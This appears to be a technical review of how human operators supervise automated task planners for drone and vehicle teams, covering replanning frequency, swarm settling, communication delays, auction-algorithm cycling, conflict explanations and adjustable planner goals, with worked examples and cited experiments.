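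Handling more requests is sometimes better for the operator, however. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways for remote operators to guide automated cars past road works. Operators could handle several requests at once, and they were more satisfied with two than with one. More simultaneous requests also didn't make the cars' movements clearly more variable. The number of requests an operator could handle depended largely on how long a car could wait and how many missed requests were acceptable. OPS-USERS operators face the same trade-off between attention and delay. Unlike a car that needs help to get past road works, though, their vehicles are already working when a replan prompt appears, and the prompt only offers a possible improvement.

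Better alerts can also reduce how often people step in. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, participants watched several automated vehicles and decided which ones to pass to a separate remote operator. Some events were deliberately ambiguous, such as a vehicle staying in place after a traffic light turned green. A visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions.

The replan prompt in OPS-USERS gives the operator less information, since it signals only that another schedule has a higher score. Cummings and colleagues point out that such a planner will treat a schedule as better even if its score is just 1% higher, while a person may consider the two equally good. Requiring a bigger improvement before each prompt would demand less of the operator's attention without imposing a fixed interval between prompts. The 10% and 5% thresholds in OPS-USERS were used in different experiments, so the results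 can't show which worked better for operators.

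## How repeated replanning disturbs plans already under way

Replanning too often could hurt performance even if operators could review schedules instantly. A vehicle halfway to a target loses its progress if the next plan sends it somewhere else.

### A drone that keeps turning back

Suppose a drone is midway between two equally valuable targets, A and B, each 10 time units away. Every 2 units, the planner scores both targets and sends the drone towards the higher-scoring one. The scores contain small random errors, perhaps because the sensors misjudge where the targets are. The drone sets off towards A. Two units later, the errors give B the higher score, so the drone turns round, and after another 2 units it is back where it started. If the errors keep alternating, it never reaches either target.

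Perfect alternation is the worst case. If each new plan picks A or B by the equivalent of a coin toss, the drone needs 25 legs on average to reach a target, which takes 50 time units instead of 10. For a planning interval of *T* units that divides evenly into 10, the average is 100/*T*:

| Time between plans | Average time to reach a target |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 |

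The coin toss exaggerates the problem, because most planners take distance into account. If a target's score is its value minus the distance left, one leg towards A gives A a lead of 4 points, and a second leg gives it a lead of 8. If errors can shift the comparison by at most 6 points, the drone can't turn back after two legs in the same direction. Repeated turning back is most likely when the errors are large compared with the weight the score gives to distance.

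Engineers call this behaviour churning. *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments* (Southern, 2010) explains that several near-optimal plans may have almost the same score, so replanning at short intervals with noisy information can produce inconsistent results. *CC-OPI* (2026), a paper on drone swarms with limited communication, measures how often tasks move from one drone to another and how much flight distance reassignment wastes. In the coin-toss example with 2-unit legs, the drone wastes 40 of its 50 units on average. A planner that never changes its plan would waste nothing by this measure, even if it ignored an urgent new target.

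### Ways to steady the plan

One remedy is to filter the information before it reaches the planner. A simple filter might set each new estimate to three-quarters of the old estimate plus a quarter of the latest reading. If the errors are independent, this reduces their typical size by about 62%. But when a target's value actually jumps, the filter needs three updates to register more than half of the change. Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues, in *Real-time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments*, extended CBBA, the auction algorithm the vehicles use, to make it less sensitive to sensor noise and so reduce repeated changes to flight paths.

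Alighanbari and How built the filtering into task assignment. Their method penalizes changes to the assignment and adjusts the penalties during the mission, based on earlier changes of plan. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) also describes a penalty for each defending vehicle that switches to a different attacker, so a plan that redirects six vehicles needs a much larger benefit than one that redirects a single vehicle. The penalty discourages unnecessary changes, but it can also delay a reorganization that the team needs. The full optimization required too much computation, so the algorithm in that paper assigns the defenders first and then uses a simpler rule to prevent unnecessary switching.

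A planner can also require a minimum improvement before it switches. In *LAEI* (2026), a mothership swaps two drones' destinations only if this shortens their combined distance by more than a set margin. *Eureka* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents for scientific research, includes a proof of why the margin matters. If a system switches back and forth at a single threshold and the true signal sits exactly there, errors of any size can make it switch at every step. In the drone example, a margin of 6 points would prevent every reversal, because the errors can't shift the comparison by more than that. But if B really becomes 5 points better, the drone may still carry on to A.

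The 5% threshold for replan prompts in OPS-USERS only partly protects plans already under way, because it does not limit unprompted replanning or task swaps among the vehicles.

Some planners replan only when particular events occur. The system in *HULK* (2026) replans when a team has finished more than half of its assigned tasks, when new missions arrive, or when part of the team can't carry out its plan. Under these rules, random errors in the scores don't trigger a new plan, and a gradual real change, such as a target slowly becoming more urgent, doesn't either unless someone enters it as a new mission.

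The planner can also leave most of the assignment alone. *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation* (Buckman, Choi and How, 2018) adapts CBBA so that each vehicle gives up only the tasks it added last when a new task arrives. If three vehicles hold four tasks each and each gives up one, the team has to auction four tasks, including the new one, instead of thirteen. Vehicles can safely give up the last tasks they added because none of their other bids depend on them. This lets the team reach agreement faster, but it may miss a better plan that requires moving earlier tasks.

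Partial replanning can also cause churning. The task a vehicle added last may come first on its route, so the vehicle may already be flying towards it.

### Leaving a swarm to settle

Waiting before sending a new command can help even when the information is perfect. Each robot in a swarm follows simple rules about its neighbours, and the group's behaviour emerges from those rules. After a command, the robots need time to settle into the new behaviour. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for the idea that an operator may need to let a swarm stabilize before giving it another command. The older term "neglect tolerance" refers to how long an operator can ignore a robot before performance suffers.

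Waiting to redirect even a single robot can save time. Suppose a robot's speed always equals its distance from its goal, so it slows down as it approaches. It starts at position 0 and heads for 10, but the operator now wants it at 8. If the operator changes the goal at once, the robot takes about 4.4 time units to get within 0.1 of 8. If the operator changes the goal as the robot passes 8, it takes 1.6 to get there, because the more distant goal kept it moving faster. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that this effect exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to intervene.

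The evidence from people is less clear. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 participants guided 40 simulated robots in a search for 40 targets. After each heading command, the robots set off in somewhat different directions, then gradually aligned by averaging their headings with their neighbours'. Each participant completed one mission without communication delay, one with a 10-second delay each way, and one with the same delay plus a display that predicted the robots' positions.

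| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commands | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

Connectivity measures how well the network of neighbouring robots holds together. With a delay, participants gave fewer commands and the swarm stayed better connected, which Walker and colleagues see as considerable support for neglect benevolence. But the swarm found significantly fewer targets with the delay alone (p = 0.021), and about as many with the predictive display added as without any delay. The delay also made the swarm harder to control, so the experiment can't show whether waiting would help an operator who has up-to-date information.

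Participants in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) learned to approximate the best time to intervene, and displaying the quantities on which the robots were trying to agree helped them. They still almost always acted too early, according to Li, Nam and colleagues in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*. Li and colleagues gave 11 people an algorithm that chose a sequence of swarm behaviours to fit durations the user entered, while another 10 worked without it. The two groups' path lengths didn't differ significantly (p = 0.437), but the first group used the algorithm for only about a quarter of their sequences. Everyone also had to plan the whole sequence in advance, so the study didn't test whether such an aid improves timing during a mission.

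Operators may become more patient with experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), experienced operators gave a robot more time to work alone, while novices relied on obvious signs such as the robot stopping. One experienced participant still thought afterwards the robot might have corrected itself if they had waited longer.

*Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall) gives more direct evidence that commands can stop a swarm from settling. In the experiment, 36 people guided 100 simulated robots that had to agree on the best of several sites. One group could place up to eight beacons at a time to attract robots, and a second group could place one. A third group could also place one, but software limited how many robots responded.

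| | Eight beacons | One beacon | One beacon with limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swarm chose the best site | 25 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Swarm reached no decision in time | 7 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 6 of 36 |

Without human input, the swarm chose the best site in 34% of simulations, so operators seem to have helped in all three groups. But some operators with eight beacons kept placing them, which prevented the robots from agreeing on a site. When the site information on the screen was accurate, operators with one beacon succeeded in 11 of 12 runs, compared with 6 of 12 for those with eight. When the site qualities were mislabelled, those with one beacon succeeded in 7 of 12 and those with eight in 11 of 12. Neither difference is statistically significant alone, but the overall interaction between the number of beacons and the accuracy of the information is (p = 0.024). Operators with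 more beacons tended to explore more and check what the screen showed them, which probably helped when it was wrong.

The software limits worked well with simulated operators, including one that kept sending robots to the wrong site. They worked less well with real people, partly because operators sometimes had too little influence to break a tie between two similar sites. A rule that forces operators to wait can therefore also block useful corrections.

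These results carry over only partly to OPS-USERS. *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, 2017) distinguishes swarms from multi-robot teams, which have explicit goals and plans. The OPS-USERS vehicles are a multi-robot team in this sense. With good communication they can divide their tasks quickly, so the operator has little reason to wait for them to settle. The operator has more reason to wait when messages are slow, because a new task list may arrive before the vehicles have agreed how to divide the last one.

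### When messages arrive late

Southern tested the effects of slow communication in 3,780 simulated ten-minute OPS-USERS missions. A program replaced the operator, using response times based on those of earlier participants, and had a 32% chance of trying to change each proposed plan. Southern varied the prompt interval from 30 to 120 seconds and the delay on each communication link from 0 to 10 seconds. The missions used three networks connecting a ground station and four vehicles. In the first, all five were directly linked. In the second, the ground station connected two groups of vehicles. In the third, all five formed a ring in which messages travelled one way.

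In the ring with 10-second delays, a message from the ground station takes 10 seconds to reach the first vehicle and 40 to reach the last. Between those times, some vehicles work from the new task list and others from the old one. An operator who approves a new plan every 30 seconds would send each new list before the last vehicle had received the previous one. The vehicles may also have different locations for the same targets, because their latest observations haven't reached the whole group.

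| Measure | Effect of raising the delay from 0 to 10 seconds | Ring compared with full network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area covered | About 4 percentage points lower | No significant difference |
| Targets found | About 3 points lower | No significant difference |
| Time that targets were tracked | About 4 points lower in the full and grouped networks, 15 in the ring | About 4 points lower |
| Hostile targets destroyed | About 17 points lower | 8–9 points lower |

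Search performance fell only slightly, and most of the loss appeared with delays of 4 seconds or less. Tracking and attacks depend more than searching does on messages to and from the ground station. The grouped network performed about as well as the full one, probably because every vehicle still had a direct link to the ground station.

More frequent replanning didn't make up for poor communication. Shorter prompt intervals improved tracking and reduced the area covered, but Southern found no evidence that these effects depended on the delay (p = 0.404) or the network (p = 0.564). Frequent replanning also showed no sign of doing more harm when messages were slow, even though the vehicles would then have had conflicting task lists more often.

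The simulated operator limits what these results can show about people. It didn't change its behaviour when messages were late, whereas a person might have waited for the vehicles to catch up. Southern also programmed it to act on only 40% of messages about unknown targets when prompts came every 30 seconds, compared with 70% at longer intervals. Those rates came from earlier participants, but they put the 30-second missions at a disadvantage unrelated to how the vehicles respond to new plans.

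The simulated sensors had no noise, so the missions couldn't test the kind of churning in the drone example. Southern also didn't measure reassignments or wasted distance. Late messages may have made vehicles turn back more often, but the four performance measures can't distinguish that from time spent waiting for instructions.

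## When an operator's change conflicts with the algorithm's assumptions

An operator's plan can differ from the scheduler's even when every message arrives on time, because the two use different models of the mission. Clare describes a three-way mismatch between the real world, the model of it that engineers built into the algorithm, and the operator's model.

Suppose a headwind has picked up and the helicopter has only 20 minutes of fuel left. The scheduler predicts 30 because its fuel model ignores wind. The operator still assumes 40, the figure they saw when they last checked ten minutes ago. If the operator changes the plan to use the extra ten minutes, the plan, which already needed more fuel than the helicopter has, will need even more.

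An operator clicks the same button to reject a plan whether the algorithm's model is wrong or their own is. The operator's change should go through if the algorithm has missed something, but when the operator has missed something, more information would help and more control might do harm.

### Forced tasks push others out

Because the vehicles have limited fuel and time, a what-if assignment often replaces another task in the plan, even though the operator sees it as an addition.

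Suppose the helicopter has 40 minutes of fuel left and three search tasks, each taking 12 minutes including travel. The operator requires it to add a harbour task, which takes 15. The total is now 51 minutes, so the helicopter has to drop one of the other tasks, which brings the total down to 39. If the harbour took 17 minutes, dropping one task would leave 41, and the helicopter would have to drop two.

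Another vehicle may be able to take over a dropped task, depending on its capabilities. The boat can search a cove but not an inland road, and searching the cove may make it late to a target it was due to track. An operator could easily miss this delay, because the coloured shapes in the Schedule Comparison Tool show what share of the tasks a schedule includes, not how late the vehicles will reach them.

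New search tasks can have similar effects. Clare and colleagues point out that operators who disliked the vehicles' search or tracking patterns could create tasks to force a reallocation. This is an indirect way to steer, and an operator who creates three tasks to make one vehicle turn west also gives the team three more tasks to do.

### Knowledge that the model can't represent

An OPS-USERS operator can give the scheduler most of what they know about a place only by creating a task with a location, a priority and a time window. The commander's interest in the harbour fits this format fairly well, since the operator can create a high-priority search task there. But the task has the same priority as every other high-priority task, including some that may matter more.

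Some of what an operator knows is hard to express as task priorities. Suppose an enemy boat can leave the harbour by either of two channels, so a search is useful only if two vehicles cover both channels at once. Ordinary CBBA, the auction the vehicles use, treats these as two separate tasks. It might give both to one vehicle, and the boat could leave by one channel while the vehicle searched the other. Raising the priority of both searches wouldn't help, because CBBA still wouldn't require them to happen at the same time.

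*Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, by Whitten, Choi and colleagues, describes an extension of CBBA that can handle such links, including links in timing. Roughly, a vehicle using the pessimistic bidding strategy bids on a linked task only after the team has claimed the task it depends on, while a vehicle using the optimistic strategy can bid earlier. Designers must still foresee the type of link, and operators must have time to enter it.

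Operators may also not think in the terms the algorithm needs. Clare and colleagues describe a study in which Hanson and colleagues found that people planning drone routes thought less about numerical optimization than about overall goals and tactics. An operator who wants to "keep the enemy bottled up" has to turn that goal into tasks and priorities, and can lose part of its meaning in doing so.

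### Sound assignments that look like mistakes

Sometimes there is a good reason for the scheduler's assignment that the operator can't see. Suppose a new task appears six minutes' flight from the helicopter, which is circling without a task, and the scheduler assigns it to the boat, which needs 15 minutes to get there. The helicopter has only ten minutes of fuel left, and the trip there and back would take 12. To an operator who doesn't know this, the assignment looks like an obvious error.

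In the experiment with adjustable objective weights, one participant complained that the scheduler left tasks unassigned while vehicles seemed idle. Another wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." In the later trust experiment, an operator lost trust because the scheduler sometimes favoured lower-priority tasks. A sound plan can also favour lower-priority tasks, for example when only the boat can do the high-priority task and it is refuelling.

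Clare suggests that operators may have overlooked refuelling, speed or differences in what the vehicles could do. That probably explains some of the complaints, but he doesn't report checking the disputed assignments, and the scheduler had weaknesses. One operator objected that a vehicle moved in directions that "didn't seem logical" and wanted it to search the west if most of that side was still unsearched. A search algorithm that looks only four waypoints ahead can produce such movements, and in such a case the operator could well be right.

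Clare argues that designers should make the automation show the reasons for its decisions, rather than train operators to understand how it makes them. In the helicopter example, one line stating that the helicopter has 10 minutes of fuel and needs 12 would be enough. That line would also help an operator who knew the fuel gauge was faulty, because they would see which assumption to challenge.

### A new task that stops the vehicles from agreeing

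CBBA guarantees agreement when taking on other tasks never increases the amount a given task adds to a vehicle's score. An operator's change can also break this condition.

Suppose the score is the value of the tasks minus the distance travelled. A vehicle at position 0 gains 12 − 5 = 7 from a task worth 12 at position 5. If it is already going to position 2, the same task requires only 3 more units of travel, so it adds 12 − 3 = 9. This increase in added value violates an assumption of the proof.

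In an example of what can go wrong, vehicle 1 is at kilometre 0, vehicle 2 is at kilometre 24, and task A, worth 12 points, is at kilometre 11. Vehicle 1 would gain 1 point by doing A and vehicle 2 would lose 1, so only vehicle 1 bids, and it gets the task. The operator then adds task B, also worth 12 points, at kilometre 14.

| | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First task added | A, with a bid of 1 | B, with a bid of 2 |
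| Second task added | B, with a bid of 9 | A, with a bid of 9 |
| After they exchange bids | Loses A, so drops B as well | Loses B, so drops A as well |
| Next round | Can't beat 9 for A, and B alone would lose 2 points | Can't beat 9 for B, and A alone would lose 1 point |

The team had one task assigned before the operator asked for another, and now neither vehicle has a task. When the vehicles next exchange messages, they learn that both tasks are free, and the bidding starts again from the first row.

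In 2012, Johnson, Choi and colleagues described this kind of cycle and published a repair in *Allowing Non-Submodular Score Functions in Distributed Task Allocation*. They report that non-submodular scores, in which a task's added value can rise, very often cause cycling in practice. There is no simple way to detect a cycle, because it can involve any number of vehicles and tasks, and breaking one doesn't stop the vehicles from entering another.

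An older remedy is to calculate every bid as if the vehicle travelled straight to the task from its starting point. The bids then can't rise, so the auction reaches a stable assignment, but they don't reflect the travel saved by doing nearby tasks together. In the example, vehicle 1 would get A and vehicle 2 would get B, for a total of 3 points, although vehicle 2 could have scored 11 by doing both.

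The repair separates the score a vehicle uses to choose its tasks from the bid it announces to the others. The vehicle still ranks tasks by their true added score, but it never announces a bid higher than one already in its bundle:

announced bid = the lower of the task's true added score and the lowest bid already in the bundle

Vehicle 1 now announces 1 each for A and B. Vehicle 2 announces 2 for each and wins both, so the team scores 11, the best possible total.

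The proof relies on each vehicle responding only to the others' bids, not to the scores behind them. The announced bids never rise along a bundle, so some score that meets the condition could have produced the same bids, and the auction settles just as it would with that score. Each vehicle must get the same score every time it evaluates the same situation, so a planner that estimates uncertain travel times by random sampling has to reuse its samples.

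The original guarantee that the team gets at least half the best possible score also holds, but only for this imaginary score. If vehicle 2 lacks the right sensor for A, it bids only on B, and its bid of 2 beats vehicle 1's announced bid of 1. Vehicle 1 keeps A, and the total is 3. Vehicle 1 could have scored 10 by doing both, but the repair kept its bid on B below what B was worth to it.

In simulations with six vehicles and up to 50 tasks, the repaired version scored much higher than CBBA with the older remedy, and about as high as a central greedy planner. Johnson and colleagues also expect its plans to change less from one replan to the next, because it accounts for travel between tasks from the start. Vehicles would then turn back less often, which can be a problem with frequent replanning. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations*, from October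 2026, uses the same repair for satellites.

Whether an operator can trigger this problem depends mainly on the scoring formula. If the formula subtracts a penalty for travel or fuel use, one new search task in the wrong place may trigger it, and the operator has no reason to suspect this. Designers should therefore build in the repair, or another safeguard, before they let operators add tasks freely.

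### Should operators be able to choose the vehicle?

In the trust experiment, 35% of the 48 operators wrote that they wanted to assign vehicles themselves because they disagreed with the scheduler's choices. One disliked being unable to "force a UV to perform a certain task immediately". Others may have felt the same without mentioning it.

Search tasks were the nearest substitute, but they were unreliable. One operator usually placed them to influence a vehicle's path and found that this "did not always have the desired effect". The team might have given the task to a different vehicle or left it out of the schedule.

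Direct assignment makes the most sense when the operator knows something about one particular vehicle. If the helicopter's camera has fogged up, for example, the operator would want to send another vehicle. An OPS-USERS operator can't choose which vehicle goes, and if they create another search task, the planner might assign the helicopter again. The simulated missions included no faults of this kind.

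Clare argues that the ban is justified because the scheduling problem is complex, time is short and operators could become overloaded. However, his evidence on workload comes from two systems with different planners.

Operators are also likely to make some assignments worse. Suppose the helicopter can reach target A in 4 minutes and target B in 5, while the boat needs 6 minutes for A and 20 for B. Total travel time is lowest, at 11 minutes, if the helicopter goes to B and the boat to A. An operator may well send the helicopter to A because it is nearer, which leaves B to the boat and raises the total to 24 minutes. With four vehicles and a dozen tasks, an operator has little chance of finding the best assignment in a few seconds. Cummings and colleagues found that human guidance didn't significantly improve tasks that needed precise, rapid calculation, but their operators couldn't choose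 vehicles, so the study doesn't show what would have happened if they could.

An operator who directly assigns the boat to a target also has to remember to release it once the assignment no longer makes sense. Otherwise, the scheduler will keep planning around that assignment.

Overall, these arguments favour letting operators assign tasks directly as an exception, while the scheduler makes most of the choices. The system that Ramchurn and colleagues tested already worked this way, letting a person fix individual pairings. Previewing which tasks would be late or left out, and giving each order an expiry time, would deal with much of the risk. A third of operators wanted more control, but that doesn't show they would have used it well. A fair test would use the same planner and missions with and without direct assignment, and include some vehicle faults.

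### Explaining why a request doesn't fit

When OPS-USERS can't fit a task into the plan, the task pops back out of the triangle without an explanation. A planner could instead show which requirements conflict, or the smallest change that would make room for the task.

Suppose the operator asks for a search of the harbour by 14:15, and the planner finds that these three requirements can't all hold:

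- The helicopter tracks the hostile target until 14:20.
- A vehicle finishes searching the harbour by 14:15.
- Only the helicopter can search the harbour.

This is a minimal conflict, because removing any one of the three requirements makes the other two compatible. The operator can now see which requirements to choose between, and may know that one of them is wrong. If the helicopter needs 7 minutes to reach the harbour and 5 to search it, the planner could also suggest moving the deadline to 14:32.

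*Modeling and Explaining an Industrial Workforce Allocation and Scheduling Problem* (Bleukx, Boumazouza and colleagues, 2025) tests methods of this kind on work schedules from an aircraft factory. Teams there move parts between buildings, with about 68 tasks in an average eight-hour shift. Bad weather, absences and broken vehicles disrupt the schedule. The staff who repair it by hand have little time, so they often postpone the affected tasks. The researchers generated 4,663 disrupted cases, using settings they designed with those staff.

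| Method | Average result | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find any minimal conflict | 4.6 conflicting requirements | 1.1 seconds |
| Find the smallest conflict | 4.4 conflicting requirements | 2.1 seconds, but 6% of cases timed out |
| Find the fewest requirements to remove | 6.7 requirements, including 6.3 tasks | 0.8 seconds |
| Let tasks change time and team | About 1 task dropped | Limited to 25 seconds |

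Searching for the smallest possible conflict shortened the explanation by only about 0.1 requirements, which was hardly worth the effort. Letting tasks' start times change made a much bigger difference. The method that removed requirements kept all start times fixed, so it had to drop a task even if starting it slightly later would have kept it in the plan.

Explaining one conflict may not solve the problem, because a disrupted schedule can contain several. If staff fix them one at a time, they may remove more tasks than necessary. Methods that repair the whole schedule avoid this, but they may have to move a lot of other work. When Bleukx and colleagues set the solver to first save as many tasks as possible and then avoid switching teams, about 8 tasks changed teams and 23 changed time. With three other orders of preference, 22 or 23 tasks changed teams and about 17 changed time. They propose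 showing staff several of these repairs, which staff could adapt or combine using knowledge that isn't in the model.

Another approach is for the planner to propose plans that violate some constraints. Howe and colleagues' satellite scheduler did this when no plan could meet them all. The user chose the least bad plan and corrected it by hand.

The factory methods would need some changes to suit a team of drones. The method that looked for the fewest requirements to remove counted them all equally, so it could drop one vital task to save two trivial ones. A military planner would need to weight them by priority. The calculation would also be harder because a drone's travel time depends on its previous task, whereas each factory task included the trip back to base, so its duration didn't depend on what came before. However, a drone team usually has far fewer tasks. Bleukx and colleagues had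 shown that a computer could produce these explanations quickly, but they were still setting up a user study and had not shown that the explanations helped anyone.

CBBA can also miss a valid schedule, as it did in the earlier example of the harbour and the inland village. An operator who read "no vehicle available" for the village would have been misled. Unlike CBBA, the solvers that Bleukx and colleagues used can prove that no valid schedule exists. Unless an exact solver has proved this, the display should read "no plan found" rather than "impossible".

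## Changing the planner's goals and constraints during a mission

The scheduler ranks schedules by a weighted sum of several measures, so an operator who changes the weights can change which schedule comes out on top. Suppose it rates two schedules from 0 to 1 on area coverage and target tracking. As in OPS-USERS, an objective has a weight of 1 when the operator turns it on and 0.05 when it is off:

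| | Area coverage | Target tracking | Score with only coverage on | Score with only tracking on | Score with both on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule X | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.920 | 0.445 | 1.30 |
| Schedule Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.545 | 0.925 | 1.40 |

X has 0.4 more coverage and 0.5 less tracking, so it scores higher only if coverage has more than 1.25 times the weight of tracking. An operator who thought coverage was 1.5 times as important as tracking would want X, but with just on and off settings, they could get it only by almost switching tracking off. Clare and colleagues chose the two settings because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

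Some schedules never score highest, whatever the weights. Suppose a schedule Z has 0.65 for coverage and 0.6 for tracking. Either X or Y scores higher than Z under any weights, but Z is the only one of the three with at least 0.6 on both measures, which a commander may want. The operator would have to enter that minimum as a constraint, a condition that a plan must meet however well it scores otherwise.

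The OPS-USERS settings also changed how the vehicles behaved. Making fuel efficiency a priority slowed them down, and choosing area coverage stopped them from actively tracking targets they had already found. An operator who thought of these settings only as weights could be surprised.

### The experiment with adjustable goals

The 2012 experiment grew out of complaints about the scheduler in an earlier one. Clare reports that one participant had written that the automation "doesn't have same priorities I do". The new experiment tested whether operators would do better if they could change the automation's priorities during a mission.

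The 30 participants, whose average age was 21, formed three groups of ten. The fixed group used the scheduler's original formula. The single-goal group could select one objective at a time, and the multi-goal group could select any combination, all equally weighted. After a tutorial and 15 minutes of practice, everyone flew one mission with changing orders and one with the same order throughout, which was to track every target found and destroy the hostile ones.

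| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Area covered, targets found, tracking time, hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference between the groups |
| Correct answers to questions about the mission | Multi-goal group ahead of the single-goal group (p = 0.013) and, not quite significantly, the fixed group (p = 0.057) |
| Unknown targets correctly relabelled after new intelligence | Multi-goal (p = 0.003) and single-goal (p = 0.019) groups ahead of the fixed group |
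| Operators' ratings of their own performance and confidence | Highest in the multi-goal group |
| Satisfaction with the scheduler's plans | No significant difference |
| Changes to the objectives per mission | 28.3 in the single-goal group, 12.4 in the multi-goal group |

The questions and the relabelling measured situation awareness, or how well operators knew what was going on. Clare and colleagues suggest that choosing goals kept operators more involved in the mission. That is plausible, but the p-values for awareness and confidence are probably too low because these tests also treated each person's two missions as independent.

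The researchers measured spare mental capacity by how quickly operators reacted to chat messages. In the mission with changing orders, the multi-goal group answered both timed questions faster than the fixed group, and the single-goal group answered the first one faster. The groups showed no such difference on two prompts to create a search task, or on any message in the other mission. Utilization and self-rated workload were also about the same in all three groups. This is weak evidence that adjustable goals free up attention, but there's no sign that the extra controls overloaded anyone.

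The lack of a difference in mission performance is also weak evidence. With ten people per group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. The fixed group's formula measured different things from the five objectives. A fairer control group would have used the five objectives with weights the researchers set in advance. Clare and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether better preset weights would have achieved everything the operators did.

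The single-goal group's one advantage was that it found more targets in the first five minutes than either of the other groups (p = 0.02 and p = 0.012), when the order was to look for new targets and treat tracking as a low priority. Choosing one goal suits an order like this much better than the order at the ten-minute mark, which put tracking first, fuel second and attacks third. The single-goal group had to keep switching between these three, which explains at least part of why it made more than twice as many changes. Four of its ten members complained in writing about being limited to one goal at a time.

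Three people in the single-goal group also destroyed a hostile target while the orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. Each violation required at least two human mistakes: making attacks a priority and then approving the launch. Clare and colleagues think the constant switching made errors more likely. The difference between three in ten and none in ten could still be due to chance (p = 0.21 by Fisher's exact test), but even one error of this kind is serious.

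Operators in all three groups found 11% more targets in the mission with changing orders (p = 0.005), even though they were busier. The orders may have helped by reminding them what to do next. The targets were also in slightly different places in the two missions, which may explain part of the gain.

In an earlier study by Bruni and Cummings, which Clare describes, people matched cruise missiles to targets and could rank the criteria that a search algorithm used. They performed about as well as people who planned more manually, but needed significantly fewer steps. Both studies suggest that adjustable goals make the work easier or more pleasant without clearly improving the plans.

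### Worse planning or different goals?

In the six-person study by Forest and colleagues, some interfaces had sliders for weighting five factors: target value, risk, the share of missiles used, distance and mission time. The plans with the best target value and mission time came from an interface without adjustable weights. Participants still gave their highest rating to the interface that gave them the most control, found the weights intuitive to adjust, and trusted the resulting plans more.

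The test's design partly explains the lower scores with adjustable weights. If a planner already maximizes the official score, changing its weights cannot raise that score. The change may still improve the plan by the operator's own standards.

Operators' goals can also change with the situation. In *Human Performance in Solving Multi-UAV Over-Constrained Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problems*, 16 people planned drone deliveries that could not meet every constraint. The type of mission had the largest effect on which constraints they relaxed. In search and rescue, they tried to get medical supplies to as many people as possible, even if some drones did not return. These plans would have scored poorly under the usual penalty for lost drones.

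People can also simply choose badly, and a researcher can sometimes show this without knowing their goals. Suppose a participant has three plans to choose from:

| Plan | Target value | Mission time | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 90 | 40 minutes | 30 |
| Q | 80 | 45 minutes | 10 |
| R | 85 | 42 minutes | 10 |

P is best by value and time. Someone who worries about risk has a good reason to choose R, but the official score would wrongly count that choice as a mistake. Nobody has a reason to choose Q, because R has a higher value, takes less time and is no riskier. Counting choices like Q would distinguish bad planning from different goals, provided the table includes everything the participant cares about.

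An operator who has a few seconds to choose, instead of several minutes, is probably more likely to pick Q by accident. Adjustable weights could therefore do more harm during a mission than Forest and colleagues' study suggests. The 2012 experiment showed no such harm to overall performance, but it could have detected only a large effect.

### Constraints in the operator's own words

Weights don't help when the planner has no measure for what the operator cares about. Suppose heavy fog prevents a drone from photographing ships in part of the sea. If the planner's model doesn't include fog, the operator can't tell the planner to avoid it. They can still tell it not to take photographs in the foggy squares of the map, because the model includes photographs and map squares.

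In *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, Singh, Miller and Reid (2021) tested whether people could find workarounds like this. They gave 24 participants, over half of them with a computer science qualification, six surveillance tasks for a team of drones. In each task, participants saw a plan and then learned of something the planner couldn't represent, such as fog, a headwind or a target carrying missiles. They drew up a better plan and wrote down what they would tell the planner to get it to produce that plan.

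The researchers translated these instructions by hand into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time:

| Operator's instruction | Meaning in the logic |
| --- | --- |
| Don't photograph anything in the fog | *Always*: no drone takes a photograph in a foggy square |
| Drone 2 should photograph both ships | *Sometime*: drone 2 has a photograph of ship 1, and *sometime* it has one of ship 2 |
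| Don't visit the base before photographing ship 1 | No drone visits the base *until* one has photographed ship 1 |

Many planners convert such a formula into a small state machine that records progress. For the last rule, the machine could have three states: no photograph yet, photograph taken, and rule broken. The planner then searches combinations of mission states and machine states for a plan that never breaks the rule. Three rules with three states each could multiply the number of situations by 27, so constraints can make planning much slower.

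Singh and colleagues scored the plans with a model that included the news, giving 20 points for each goal achieved and subtracting 1 for each action. On average, the plans with participants' constraints scored 10.2% higher than the original plans and 8.2% lower than the best possible ones. Only 9 of the 144 sets of instructions failed to improve the plan. One of those made it worse, and the participant had evidently misunderstood the news.

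In the fog task, the planner did slightly better with the participants' constraints than the participants did with their own plans (80.9 points against 79.7). Many had sent the drone on a detour in their own plans, but their instructions only ruled out photographs in the fog, so the planner could find a shorter route. In the task with the armed ship, the participants' own plans did better, because some instructions didn't produce what participants intended. They never saw the new plans, so they couldn't notice this and correct it.

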